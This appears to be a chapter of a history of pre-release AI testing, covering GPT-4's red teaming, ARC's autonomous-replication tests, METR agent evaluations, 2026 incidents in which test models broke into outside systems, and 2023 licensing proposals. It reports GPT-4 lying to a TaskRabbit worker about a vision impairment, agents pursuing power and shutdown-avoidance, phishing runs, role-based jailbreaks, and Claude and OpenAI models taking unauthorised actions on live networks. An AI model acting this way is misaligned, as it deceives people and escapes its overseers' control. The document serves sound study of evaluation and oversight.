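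| Disinformation | It could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor | It invented facts, which matters where a propagandist needs to be accurate |
| Privacy | It could combine scattered facts, such as linking a university email address to a local telephone code | It needed outside data to help identify a private person |
| Bias | It repeated stereotypes, and one tester found more invented facts in Farsi than in English | Safety training removed much of the openly abusive text, but some stereotypes remained |

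The finding on weapons is the most serious in the table and among the hardest to check. OpenAI wrote that red teamers researched the same questions with GPT-4 and with traditional search engines, and finished sooner with GPT-4. It did not say how many people or questions were involved, or how much time GPT-4 saved on average. Gaulkin wrote that no one had rigorously compared GPT-4's speed with that of other methods. The tests support the claim that GPT-4 could save a would-be weapons maker some time, but they don't show how much it would help the person succeed.

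Kahn was not alarmed. John Burden, a University of Cambridge researcher who had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, doubted that research was the biggest obstacle to making such weapons. OpenAI also noted that a weapons maker would need equipment and materials as well as information. The red team assessed only what the model could do, not how likely anyone was to use it for this purpose.

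Two accounts of the chemistry tests are difficult to reconcile. OpenAI wrote that red teamers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. But Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, told the Financial Times that GPT-4 had suggested an entirely new nerve agent. White had connected the model to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, and the model had also found a place to make the compound. The accounts may differ partly because proposing a compound is much easier than showing that it works, and partly because White gave the model additional tools.

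The system card contains a similar demonstration with a harmless starting point. A tester gave GPT-4 tools for searching the literature, modifying molecules and checking suppliers' catalogues, then asked for an alternative to a leukaemia drug. The model found alternatives that were for sale. When the tester tried to buy one, the supplier asked for a university or laboratory address, but the parcel arrived at the tester's home. OpenAI could not tell whether the supplier had recognised a university researcher or made a mistake. The case shows why testing a model without such tools can understate what people will be able to do with it.

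### What OpenAI changed, and whom it left out

OpenAI used the outside red team's prompts to teach GPT-4 which requests to refuse. Kahn and other security testers saw its answers become considerably safer over the months before launch. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University thought the company had done a "pretty darn good job" of removing overt toxicity.

OpenAI reported that the final version of GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for forbidden content. It also reported that, on a public collection of sentence openings designed to provoke abusive text, GPT-4 produced toxic continuations 0.73 percent of the time, compared with 6.48 percent for GPT-3.5. These figures measure how the model behaves when asked, so they do not show that a determined user would fail to get such content. OpenAI also published tricks that still worked on the launch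 version. One of the most effective was to assign the model a harmful role in the system message, the instructions a developer gives the model before a conversation begins.

The Financial Times wrote that White's findings had let OpenAI "ensure such results would not appear" after the public release. OpenAI was more modest, writing that it had reduced risk in many areas but that many risks remained.

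OpenAI also admitted that its choice of testers had biased the results. Most had higher degrees or industry experience, and most had ties to English-speaking Western countries. The company thought its way of finding testers favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already worried about. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi and the only African tester, said the model had at one point acted "like a white person talking to me" and had given prejudiced answers about particular groups. Roya Pakzad, who studies technology and human rights, found the problem with invented names and events in Farsi. A team of English speakers would have missed it, and OpenAI had designed and tested most of its safeguards in English.

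OpenAI later worked with more than 100 outside red teamers from 29 countries to test GPT-4o. This group was broader than the one that tested GPT-4, though a larger team does not by itself give each person more time or better access.

Several GPT-4 testers were more worried about what OpenAI would do next. Soon after the launch, it introduced plug-ins that connected ChatGPT to other companies' services. José Hernández-Orallo, an AI researcher in Valencia, had tested a "frozen" system and pointed out that internet access could make it much more powerful. OpenAI replied that it had tested the plug-ins before launching them. Heather Frase of Georgetown University argued that testing also had to continue after release because systems behave differently in real use, as Bing's users had just seen. She proposed a public register of incidents.

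### How ARC tested for autonomous replication

OpenAI treated ARC's work as part of its expert red teaming, but it was a much narrower dangerous-capability evaluation. ARC chose to test for autonomous replication because that ability could let a harmful program spread beyond anyone's control. The team wanted to know whether GPT-4 could earn money, set up copies of itself and make itself harder to stop if it ran inside a simple program on a rented server, with a little money to start and an account for using a language model.

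A language model only produces text, so ARC had to give it a way to act. The procedure went roughly like this:

1. The researchers told the model that it was running on a cloud server, listed the commands it could use, and gave it the goal of gaining power and becoming hard to shut down.
2. They asked it for plans and judged whether the plans could plausibly work.
3. The model then attempted the individual steps, writing out its reasoning before each command. It could run code, use a browser or hand part of the job to a fresh copy of itself.
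4. The program, or a researcher, carried out the command and added the result to the text in front of the model, which then chose its next step.
5. When the model failed, the researchers corrected some mistakes to see whether it would then succeed or merely fail in another way.

The tasks included setting up a freely available language model on a new server, hiding traces of activity on the current server, phishing a particular person and hiring people online for small jobs. The targets in phishing tests were ARC employees or people who had agreed to take part, such as a friend of a researcher. The researchers sometimes falsely told the model that an illegal step had worked, to see what it would do next without anyone breaking the law.

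Barnes was impressed by how quickly the model understood this complicated arrangement, which confused some people when Barnes explained it to them. But the model had trouble applying what it knew. For example, it could list the parts of a phishing campaign, but it would send the email before building the fake website the email was supposed to link to. Barnes compared its plans to a blog post that explains phishing to potential victims.

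ARC found that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. In its overview, OpenAI wrote more cautiously that the model was "probably not yet capable" of doing these things autonomously.

### The TaskRabbit conversation

One exchange from the tests became far better known than the conclusion. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. It asked the worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, apparently as a joke, whether the customer was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote, "I should not reveal that I am a robot." It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment that made the images hard to see. The worker supplied the answer.

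A researcher operated the website for GPT-4, because ARC had no good way to connect the model to the internet at the time. The model wrote instructions to describe a page or click on something, and the researcher followed them. The researcher also copied the model's messages into the TaskRabbit chat. The system card's short account did not mention the researcher, and readers disagreed afterwards about whether the model had deceived anyone.

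Barnes accepted that having a human browse for the model was in some sense a substantial intervention, but did not think it had affected the conclusions much. The team had been fairly confident that models would soon be able to browse by themselves, and by June 2023 they could, using plug-ins. This is a good answer to the complaint that a human did the clicking and copying. The most important parts of the episode were the reason for lying and the lie itself, and the model wrote both.

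It is unclear how much of the initiative came from the model. One of the tasks ARC had set it was to get people on services like TaskRabbit to do simple jobs, and the researchers' instructions had given it a goal that honesty could obstruct. The system card does not include the full instructions for this conversation, and OpenAI warned that it had hand-picked the card's examples. The episode is evidence that GPT-4 could invent a plausible excuse when a lie helped with an assigned task. It does not show how often the model would do so, or whether it would try to deceive someone without such a task.

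The worker, unlike the targets of the phishing tests, had not agreed to take part. An ARC employee was supervising and would have taken over if the model had been about to upset the worker. ARC Evals later adopted a stricter rule for its published experiments, telling the people running them to stop an agent that was about to deal with someone who had not consented. It noted that the TaskRabbit test had not followed these guidelines.

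### Why the card asked for more tests

OpenAI wrote that ARC would still need to test the launch version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could make "a reliable judgement" about that version.

ARC had received several early versions of GPT-4 but not the final one, which could take in more text at once and was better at solving problems in some cases. Both improvements were directly relevant to why the earlier versions had failed. Setting up a server can take dozens of commands, and the output of each adds to the text the model has to process. A model that loses the beginning of that text may repeat steps or stray from its task. ARC's negative result was therefore weaker evidence about the model OpenAI launched than about the versions ARC tested.

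Fine-tuning was important because it can remove habits that hide what a model can do, such as refusing or insisting that a task is impossible. ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4, so its researchers tried to imitate the effect. Sometimes they had the model propose several actions and picked the most promising. They also edited out mistakes such as invented facts, because they assumed further training could have prevented them.

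These corrections made the test more demanding than simply watching the model fail, but they also made the result depend on the researchers' opinion of which mistakes were easy to fix. If the researchers mistook an easy problem for a hard one, they would underestimate the model, and nobody could find out without doing the training.

OpenAI launched GPT-4 before either kind of experiment had been done. The conditional promise that ARC's team wrote down in September 2022 would have required a developer to know whether its model had crossed the threshold before training a larger one. The test of GPT-4 could not have supported a decision about whether to train a larger model. Soon after the launch, a defender of the project wrote in an online discussion that the evaluations did not yet provide convincing evidence about dangerous capabilities and were best seen as practice in conducting such evaluations.

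### Four agents and twelve tasks

The team's first public report supplied some of what was missing. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, tested four "agents", each of which combined a language model with a program that let it act:

| Agent | Language model | Program around it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-simple | The version on sale from 14 March 2023 | Reasoning out loud and running commands |
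| GPT-4-delegate | The same | Also passed jobs to fresh copies and used a web browser |
| GPT-4-early-delegate | A version that OpenAI had given to outside testers before release | The same as GPT-4-delegate |
| Claude-assistant | Anthropic's Claude 1.3 | Similar, with instructions laid out as a conversation |

Two of the agents used a released version of GPT-4, which met one of the requests in the system card. The other remained unmet because the researchers still had not fine-tuned the models.

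Kinniment and colleagues also broadened the subject from replication to "autonomous replication and adaptation". A system had this ability if it could make money, use money or other resources to get more computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and change its approach when a strategy failed. The researchers deliberately did not require it to steal its own weights or escape from its developer, because they wanted a low score to be reassuring even if someone else stole or leaked the weights.

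The twelve tasks ranged from finding a password in a computer's files and listing the BBC's most-read articles to carrying out a phishing attack. Tasks in between included creating a Bitcoin wallet, making a telephone call through an online service, counting the dogs in a picture and finding the email addresses of a company's new employees. One of the hardest was retraining a small language model to handle longer texts.

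A researcher watched each attempt but generally did not help, whereas in the earlier tests researchers had chosen among the model's suggestions and corrected its errors. The main exception was when an agent refused a task by writing that it could not complete it. The researcher then replaced that sentence with a statement that the agent would make a plan, and the agent usually carried on.

All four agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often made plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, but they could not recover when something went wrong in a complex task. In the phishing test, GPT-4-delegate was supposed to obtain the Harvard login details of a real student, who had agreed to take part. It took more than a hundred actions, including ten refusals that the researchers overrode. Early on, it did not mention Harvard when it handed the research to a copy of itself. The copy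 researched someone else with the same name, so the agent wrote an email tailored to the wrong person's interests.

Kinniment and colleagues chose tasks that they thought were easier than surviving in the real world. An agent that could replicate and adapt should have been able to do most or all of them, so the failures were evidence that these agents were far from being able to do so. A perfect score would have been less informative, because an agent might complete all twelve tasks and still be unable to support itself.

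Each agent in the study tried each task once, for a total of 48 runs, so the study could not measure how reliably an agent would succeed. The programs around the models could also have been improved. One reader reported that GPT-4 had written a script that counted dogs reasonably well, with no feedback except the script's error messages. Another said that a commercial browsing agent had found the addresses of two people who had joined a company in the previous seven months, just outside the six months that the task allowed. These trials were informal, but they suggest that the published scores underestimated what people could get from the same generation of models.

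The researchers wrote that their tests could not rule out autonomous replication in a future model trained with, say, 100 times as much effective computing power, unless developers also ran tests during training. They expected that fine-tuning existing models, even for some other purpose, could produce much more competent agents.

Their caution about the next generation was sensible. METR later began to measure models by how long the tasks they can complete take human programmers. According to Understanding AI, GPT-2 could complete tasks that take people about two seconds, while GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, could complete tasks that take around three hours. Much of what the agents of 2023 failed at was similar long, technical work, though progress on programming tasks is not the same as an ability to survive unaided on the internet.

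### Access and independence

OpenAI chose the limits on ARC's access. A tester who depends on a developer for the model, the time and the permission to fine-tune can only ask for more. OpenAI disclosed the limits; otherwise, readers might have taken ARC's result as a finding about the model on sale. Burden called the extent of the system card "quite novel" and could not recall another real system for which a developer had written about such dangers in any detail. He also warned that tests run by a company create pressure to "shove things under the rug".

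Secrecy made the tests harder for outsiders to check. Neither OpenAI nor the weapons experts whom Gaulkin contacted would describe the specific tests they had run. Sarah Shoker, the OpenAI researcher who led that part of the work, said the aim was to inform well-meaning readers without helping dangerous ones. That is a good reason to withhold the prompts and answers, but not the number of questions the testers asked or how they scored the results. Those details would have made it easier for readers to judge the claim about faster research.

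ARC's test was not a third-party audit either, because the team did not check OpenAI's claims or conduct against a standard. At most, the test resembled the lowest of the four assurance levels that researchers proposed in 2026. Barnes later tried to clear up the confusion, writing that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. The disclaimer is fair to METR, and it means the test does not prove that OpenAI was under outside supervision.

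Testers don't have to rely on a developer's goodwill if the developer has published the model's weights, but by then their tests come too late to influence the release. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists tests that METR ran in partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic, on models including GPT-5, and tests that it ran with no company involvement on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

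Outsiders also had no power to delay GPT-4. OpenAI did not promise in the system card to hold the model back if ARC called it unsafe. Some of ARC's supporters believed that OpenAI would have done so anyway, which is plausible because ignoring such a warning would have been embarrassing. ARC did not call the model unsafe, so this belief was never tested.

OpenAI was concerned that GPT-4 might speed up a race between AI companies and lead them to lower their safety standards, so it asked outside forecasters with strong records in prediction contests how different launch plans would affect this risk. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce it, as would a quieter publicity campaign than GPT-3 had received. OpenAI launched in March anyway. The forecasters had not weighed the benefits of an earlier release, so their prediction could not show whether waiting was better overall,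 and OpenAI called the method experimental. The company said that worry about a race was one reason it had already spent six months on safety work. Testing was part of the schedule, but OpenAI was not bound to change the launch date because of any result.

### Risks created by the tests

ARC's critics also objected that the test itself was dangerous. The researchers had told a powerful model to gain power and avoid shutdown, and given it a server, money and contact with strangers. Some readers compared this with gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more dangerous to study it. They asked what the team would have done if GPT-4 had succeeded.

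Paul Christiano, ARC's head, agreed that the comparison deserved attention and that the danger would grow as models improved and testers began to fine-tune them. But he thought ARC's test was much less likely to lead to an AI takeover than OpenAI's release of GPT-4, and even less likely compared with the training of GPT-5. He thought the risk of getting into danger by underestimating a model was much larger than the risk of causing an accident during a test, and he suspected that testers could make the difference extreme by managing the tests carefully.

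This argument was strong for GPT-4 because OpenAI was about to offer a similar or better model to the public, and many people would then connect it to their own programs without supervision. A few supervised experiments added very little to that risk. In ARC's later study, a person approved every action the model took while browsing the web, although researchers sometimes let several routine steps run together outside of browsing.

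Toran Bruce Richards, the creator of Auto-GPT, told ARC Evals that the system card's description of its test had inspired him. Auto-GPT is a popular program that lets a model work towards a goal in many steps. ARC Evals thought someone would probably have built such a program soon anyway, since developers had already created a similar tool independently. It still removed a good deal of material from its 2023 report and did not publish the code for its agents, which made the study harder for other researchers to repeat.

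In the summer of 2026, tests of more capable models caused the sort of accident the critics had feared, though on a much smaller scale than a takeover. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit flawed software. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), the models hacked the systems around the test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before it knew the source. The models also reached a customer of another company, Modal Labs.

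Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool had warned OpenAI of suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to AI agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network, but decided they did not need to stop the test.

After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, and Anthropic later counted a fourth incident. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Anthropic explained that someone had left the connection open by mistake. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributed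 the mistake to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner.

Anthropic's first search found the three incidents among more than 141,000 test runs, a rate of about one in 47,000. That rate probably understates the danger of an open connection, because many of the runs may have had no route to the internet. Testing had also grown so much in scale that no team could watch every run as it happened, as ARC's researchers could with their 48.

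These incidents don't refute Christiano's claim about takeover. Booth reported that the immediate damage at Hugging Face was limited. The tests also revealed abilities that developers needed to know about before release. But Christiano's comparison depended on release being more dangerous than testing, which is less clearly true of the models involved in 2026. Anthropic ran its cybersecurity tests without the safeguards it builds into its released models. This is standard practice, but it means an accident can expose outsiders to a more dangerous version than any customer would get.

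Christiano's defence also assumed careful management. Better separation from the internet would have prevented the incidents at Anthropic's partner, but not one at Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 a live internet connection for a cybersecurity test, and that the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

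## Licensing proposals of 2023 and the evidence an applicant would submit

OpenAI did not need anyone's permission to release GPT-4 in March 2023. Two months later its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that the government should consider licensing the most powerful models. By September, Microsoft, a group of 24 researchers and two senators had published plans of their own. All of them relied on tests before release, like those OpenAI had arranged for GPT-4. But most of the plans were vague about which models a licensing agency should cover, whose tests it should trust and which results should stop a release.

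### The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023

A subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee heard testimony from Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had founded AI companies and often criticised the field. Several senators said that Congress had acted too late on social media and should not repeat the mistake. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with the Senate to regulate them.

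Senator John Kennedy asked each witness to name two or three rules they would make if they were in charge. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, Altman's answer had three parts:

- A new agency would license any effort above a certain level of capability, and could take the licence away.
- The government would set safety standards based on dangerous-capability evaluations, including specific tests that a model must pass before deployment.
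- Independent experts would check whether the model met those standards.

Altman gave the example of testing whether a model could replicate itself and escape "into the wild", which he said OpenAI had done in the past. ARC's team had tested GPT-4 for much the same ability. Altman's answer is direct evidence that part of a licensing proposal came from a test of an unreleased model.

Altman called the third part of his proposal "independent audits", but he described checks on a model's performance, not on a company's conduct. He also told the senators that OpenAI arranged independent audits before releasing any new system. That overstated what OpenAI had done, since GPT-4's outside testers had not audited the company.

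Marcus wanted a safety review, like the one the FDA requires for drugs, whenever a company planned to give a product to as many as 100 million people. The developer would have to argue that the benefits outweighed the harms, and qualified outside scientists would review the argument. An agency would monitor the product after release and could recall it. Marcus thought an outside agency should have asked for reassurance about cybersecurity before the release of Auto-GPT, a program that lets a model pursue a goal in many steps.

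Montgomery disagreed with both of them. IBM wanted Congress to regulate risky uses of AI, such as in elections, rather than the technology itself. Under its proposal, companies would assess the impact of high-risk uses, including how their systems performed on tests for bias. Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the country needed a new agency, and Montgomery said she didn't think so. When asked whether companies should need a licence to produce these tools, she answered, "some of them potentially, yes".

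Graham compared AI to nuclear power. Nobody may build a nuclear plant without a licence from a commission, and he thought AI should work the same way. The law firm Pillsbury listed Graham, Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the senators who supported a federal AI agency at the hearing. Neither Graham's comparison nor Marcus's comparison to drugs depended on what testers had learned from GPT-4. The hearing therefore brought together two separate ideas, licensing borrowed from older industries and tests that came from AI developers and their outside partners.

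### How test results would lead to decisions

Altman did not explain how an agency would use a test result to reach a decision. Later that month, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) described a procedure. The paper addressed harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a comparable disruption of society, such as a war between states.

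The paper's procedure combined dangerous-capability evaluations with alignment evaluations, which look for harmful tendencies such as resisting shutdown or pursuing goals nobody gave the model. The paper listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattacks, deception, political strategy, acquiring weapons and "self-proliferation", which is close to what this history calls autonomous replication.

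Shevlane and colleagues proposed a cautious rule of thumb. If a model's abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm in the wrong hands, or if the model itself had harmful aims, the developer should treat it as highly dangerous. It could then release the model only with very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that the model would behave as intended. The tests would come at several stages:

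1. Before training a large model, the developer tests earlier and smaller ones and tries to predict what the new model will be able to do.
2. During training, it repeats the tests at regular intervals. If the results are worrying, it pauses, changes its methods or settles for a weaker model.
3. Before release, the developer's staff, outside researchers and independent auditors test the finished model. Regulation could set a minimum length for this stage.
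4. The developer releases the model gradually, monitors its use, and tests it again before any update that could increase the risk.

The developer would also report results to outsiders, possibly including regulators, other developers and the public. In a well-developed system, the developer might need approval from an auditor or regulator before beginning a risky training run. The paper urged governments to require outside audits of highly capable models and to make clear in regulation that developers should not deploy models posing extreme risks.

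ARC's team had written down a similar sequence in September 2022, with a threshold, a test and a promise to stop. The new paper added a regulator who could enforce it, and cited ARC's tests of GPT-4 and Claude as early examples of the evaluations it had in mind. It gave no scores that would count as dangerous. Of the 21 authors, seven had taken part in the earlier work on outside testing and audits:

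- Jack Clark had been OpenAI's policy director when it withheld GPT-2, and had helped to invent regulatory markets. By 2023 he was at Anthropic.
- Paul Christiano headed ARC while its team tested GPT-4.
- Shahar Avin, Markus Anderljung, Yoshua Bengio, Allan Dafoe and Jade Leung had, like Clark, co-written *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* in 2020. Avin was also the first author of its 2021 update in *Science*.

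Barnes also commented on the paper. Leung, who worked at OpenAI, had helped organise a workshop on dangerous-capability evaluations in February 2023, a month before OpenAI announced GPT-4. A fairly small group of people had therefore worked first on auditing proposals, then on tests, and then on a plan for regulation. Their continued involvement explains how the ideas could spread, but it doesn't show whether anyone in government adopted them. Other researchers did use the paper's terms. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) used its two kinds of evaluation to describe the field, and noted that governments increasingly included such tests in regulation.

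### Which models would need a licence

Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that a compute threshold would be the easiest way to decide which models needed a licence. An agency could raise or lower it as developers found more efficient methods. He would have preferred a threshold based on abilities, such as changing people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He also wanted to leave small companies, individual researchers and open-source developers alone. When Senator Mazie Hirono asked what a licence would look like, Altman said it was for models approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most mental work, and not for what models could do at the time. OpenAI could therefore have supported licensing and still released GPT-4 without a licence.

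A company that needs permission before it starts training has to know in advance whether the licensing rule applies. A threshold based on abilities is closer to the danger, but nobody can measure the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) discussed this problem and mentioned a threshold of 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps performed in training) as one simple option. A developer can calculate how many operations its training will use before it starts, and anyone who can pay for that much computation can probably afford to comply with the rule.

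A fixed threshold becomes less useful as methods improve. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train in 2023 would take a quarter of that in 2025, and would fall below the threshold while being just as dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering the threshold by a formula based on how well new models performed on benchmarks. They had no settled recommendation, and wrote that none of the definitions they had considered was fully satisfying.

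Microsoft also proposed changing the threshold over time. Smith (2023), the company's president, endorsed Altman's call for licences in *Governing AI*, a blueprint published nine days after the hearing. He suggested starting with a compute threshold and replacing it fairly soon with one based on abilities. Under his plan, existing laws would cover the applications that people use, a new agency would license both the training and the deployment of "highly capable" models, and the data centres that ran these models would need their own licences.

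The data centres would help enforce the other licences. Smith borrowed the idea from banks, which have to verify their customers' identities to prevent money laundering. A data centre could check that a developer had its licence, and might report any customer whose use of computing power looked like a large training run. Microsoft had built the supercomputer on which OpenAI developed its GPT models, so it was offering to put part of its own business under licence. It was also better prepared than most competitors to meet the conditions.

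In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democrat and the Republican who led the subcommittee, announced a framework for a future law. The framework, quoted in DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or "high risk" AI models* (2023), would require developers to get a licence for "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" and for models used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. It covered more than the other plans, combining Altman's focus on powerful models with IBM's focus on risky uses.

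The senators gave GPT-4, the best model of 2023, as an example of a model that should need a licence. Anderljung and colleagues thought that no existing model appeared to have sufficiently dangerous abilities and that licensing existing models could be an excessive burden. Their paper treated licences as one option for later, after governments had set standards and learned more about what developers were doing. Despite this disagreement, people often grouped the proposals together as calls for licensing.

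### Who would run the tests

Altman's plan gave roles to the developer, the agency and independent experts. Smith wanted "extensive prerelease testing by internal and external experts", a risk assessment for dangerous or unexpected abilities, and several checkpoints along the way. He also wanted developers to notify the agency before large training runs.

Microsoft's own promise in the same document was narrower. It committed to having experts "independent of the product teams" red team high-risk systems before deployment. These experts could all be Microsoft employees, so the promise did not guarantee external evaluation.

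Infradapt's *Senators Call for Government Oversight and Licensing of ChatGPT-Level AI* (2023) reported that the senators' framework made tests before deployment a condition of the licence. A company could have met this condition with its own staff. The outside check would come from the new oversight body, which could audit licence applicants, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. Of all the plans, this came closest to a third-party audit, since officials would examine the company itself and would not need an invitation.

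Anderljung and colleagues were the most specific about what outside testers needed. They wrote that testers should be skilled at bringing out a model's abilities and have the tools real users would have. Testers should also have enough time and money, because a shallow test can create false confidence, and should be able to check updates quickly. Their results should go to the public or to a regulator. GPT-4's testers had the expertise but lacked enough time and full access to the model.

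Part of the paper's method came from the GPT-4 system card. The paper argued that a model's ability is dangerous only if it significantly increases the risk beyond what people could do without the model, and it credited OpenAI with assessing GPT-4 this way. It also cited the card as an account of how a leading developer used outside experts. Seven of the paper's 24 authors had also co-written *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, so the two papers unsurprisingly recommended similar tests.

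### Results that would stop a release

Altman mentioned tests that a model would have to pass and "percentages of performance", but he gave no figures. He promised to send details when Kennedy asked for them. Smith wrote that the level of risk should determine how a company could deploy a model, but he didn't describe a result that would rule out deployment. The senators' framework listed conditions for a licence but set no pass mark.

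*Frontier AI Regulation* at least described the possible outcomes. It sorted models into four groups, with a fictional example of each.

| Risk found | Example | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that can answer children's questions about biology | Release it without further limits under these rules |
| No severe risk found, but a lot of uncertainty | An assistant that digests scientific literature as well as a person but has no new ideas | Keep the weights from risky parties and monitor use closely, perhaps for 12 months |
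| Severe risks in some uses | An assistant that helps to design vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would evade them | Verify customers, restrict fine-tuning and forbid some uses |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably control | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | Withhold it, protect it from thieves and consider deleting it |

GPT-4 probably belonged in the second group. Its testers had found no ability on the scale of the last two examples, but they had not tested it thoroughly enough to rule one out. The second group is the most useful part of the scheme because an agency would often have to decide on weak evidence. It could allow a limited release and review the model again later, whereas a simple pass or fail would force it to claim more certainty than it had.

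The table still left the hardest decision to officials, who would have to judge how much help with a pathogen counts as severe and how to measure it. Even an exact pass mark would not be enough. Suppose an agency refused a licence to any model that completed at least half of a set of 200 practice cyberattacks. Heron, the invented model, completed 45 percent before the testers fine-tuned it and 60 percent afterwards, so it would get a licence only if they stopped before fine-tuning. The rule would therefore have to specify how hard the testers must try, or a company could get a licence by stopping the test early.

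### GPT-4 as a licence application

The GPT-4 system card shows how much of this evidence a leading developer already had in 2023. The following table assumes that every plan had applied to GPT-4, although neither Altman's plan nor the one in *Frontier AI Regulation* was meant to.

| Proposal | What OpenAI would have to submit | What the system card contained | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
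| Altman | Passing results on dangerous-capability tests, confirmed by independent experts | ARC's finding that early versions were ineffective at replicating | A full test of the launch version, a pass mark and an independent verdict |
| Marcus | An argument that benefits outweighed harms, reviewed by outside scientists | An account of the risks, drawing on more than 50 outside experts | A weighing of the benefits, and reviewers who could refuse approval |
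| Smith | Notice before training, a risk assessment, and tests by insiders and outsiders at several stages | Results of internal and external tests on versions of the model | Notice to an agency, and a dated record of each test |
| Anderljung and colleagues | Tests of dangerous abilities and of how reliably people could control the model, with good access for outsiders | Tests on weapons, hacking and replication, and examples of safeguards failing | Fine-tuning by outside testers, and a rule linking the results to the release |
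| Blumenthal and Hawley | Tests before deployment and a system for managing risks, both open to official audit | Test results and a description of safeguards | Internal records that an official could inspect |

IBM's approach would have required almost nothing at this stage. The obligations would have begun when, for example, an employer used GPT-4 to choose between job applicants.

OpenAI could have supplied some of the missing items with a few more weeks or months of work, for example by letting ARC test the final version and fine-tune the model. But the government had to set the pass mark, and an independent verdict had to come from outside OpenAI. The card covered most of the subjects the proposals raised but lacked nearly everything an agency would have needed to reach a decision.

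Marcus also pointed out at the hearing that OpenAI had not disclosed what was in GPT-4's training data, so outside scientists could not tell whether a good score reflected ability or memorized answers.

Officials would also have to read test results carefully, and Microsoft's blueprint shows how easily a summary can omit caveats. Smith wrote that ARC's "rigorous testing" had clarified what the best existing models could do. According to him, ARC had concluded that GPT-4 and Claude "do not have sufficient capabilities" to evade human oversight and become hard to shut down. He repeated ARC's call for more research but did not mention the limits on ARC's tests that OpenAI had disclosed in the system card. A senator who read only the blueprint would have thought the evidence much stronger than it was.

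### The case for licensing

Fines and lawsuits come after a company has broken a rule, which is too late if a model has already helped someone start an epidemic or if thieves have copied its weights. Anderljung and colleagues compared a licence with the permission that governments require in aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. They thought a licence to deploy might not be enough, because developers often use a model internally or try it on small groups before they launch it. A licence to develop could require good security before training began.

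There are some precedents for regulating development. In the United States, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before it can fly, even for a test. Most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government, pass security checks and accept inspections. AI research differs from both because the developer may not know beforehand that it is making something dangerous. This makes the case for early checks stronger but the rules harder to write.

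Licensing would also let officials act on test results. OpenAI had been free to reject its DALL·E 2 testers' advice on faces, but under a licensing rule a similar warning could go to an official with the power to refuse a licence. Graham thought a company would behave better if the agency could put it out of business, and Altman agreed. Smith added that the country should not rely on careful developers to restrain themselves, because others would be careless or hostile.

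The public seemed receptive to licensing before GPT-4 existed. Anderljung and colleagues cited a January 2022 poll in which 52 percent of respondents supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, as the FDA does with drugs. In an April 2023 survey, 70 percent did. The earlier poll is further evidence that the idea of a licence did not come from the tests of 2022 and 2023.

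### The case against, and the replies

Licences can keep new companies out of a market, because a start-up has to hire lawyers, security staff and people who know how to run the tests before it earns anything, while an established company already has them. To address this, Altman proposed exempting smaller efforts, and Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies for smaller organisations that did need a licence. An exemption protects a start-up with a modest model but not one that hopes to overtake OpenAI, which would have to cross the threshold to succeed. For that start-up, though, the tests would probably cost little compared with training.

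Even affordable licences could concentrate power in the few companies that held them, and a government could abuse its power to refuse one. *Frontier AI Regulation* acknowledged both dangers. It called for action against abuses of market dominance and for checks on the regulator, but left the details to others.

Critics of licensing also worried, with reason, about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Microsoft offered to help governments choose the threshold, define the requirements and enforce them. *Frontier AI Regulation* had authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although it noted that they did not speak for their employers. A regulator would need such people's knowledge, because few others had worked with the most capable models.

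The paper's remedies included independent expertise, a waiting period before former regulators could work for the companies, and early advice from academics and civil society. These rules are sensible, and other regulators use similar ones. But the agency did not exist in 2023, so nobody could say how well the rules would protect it. A rule is not necessarily bad because large companies support it. IBM, which opposed a new agency, also had a commercial interest in what Congress decided.

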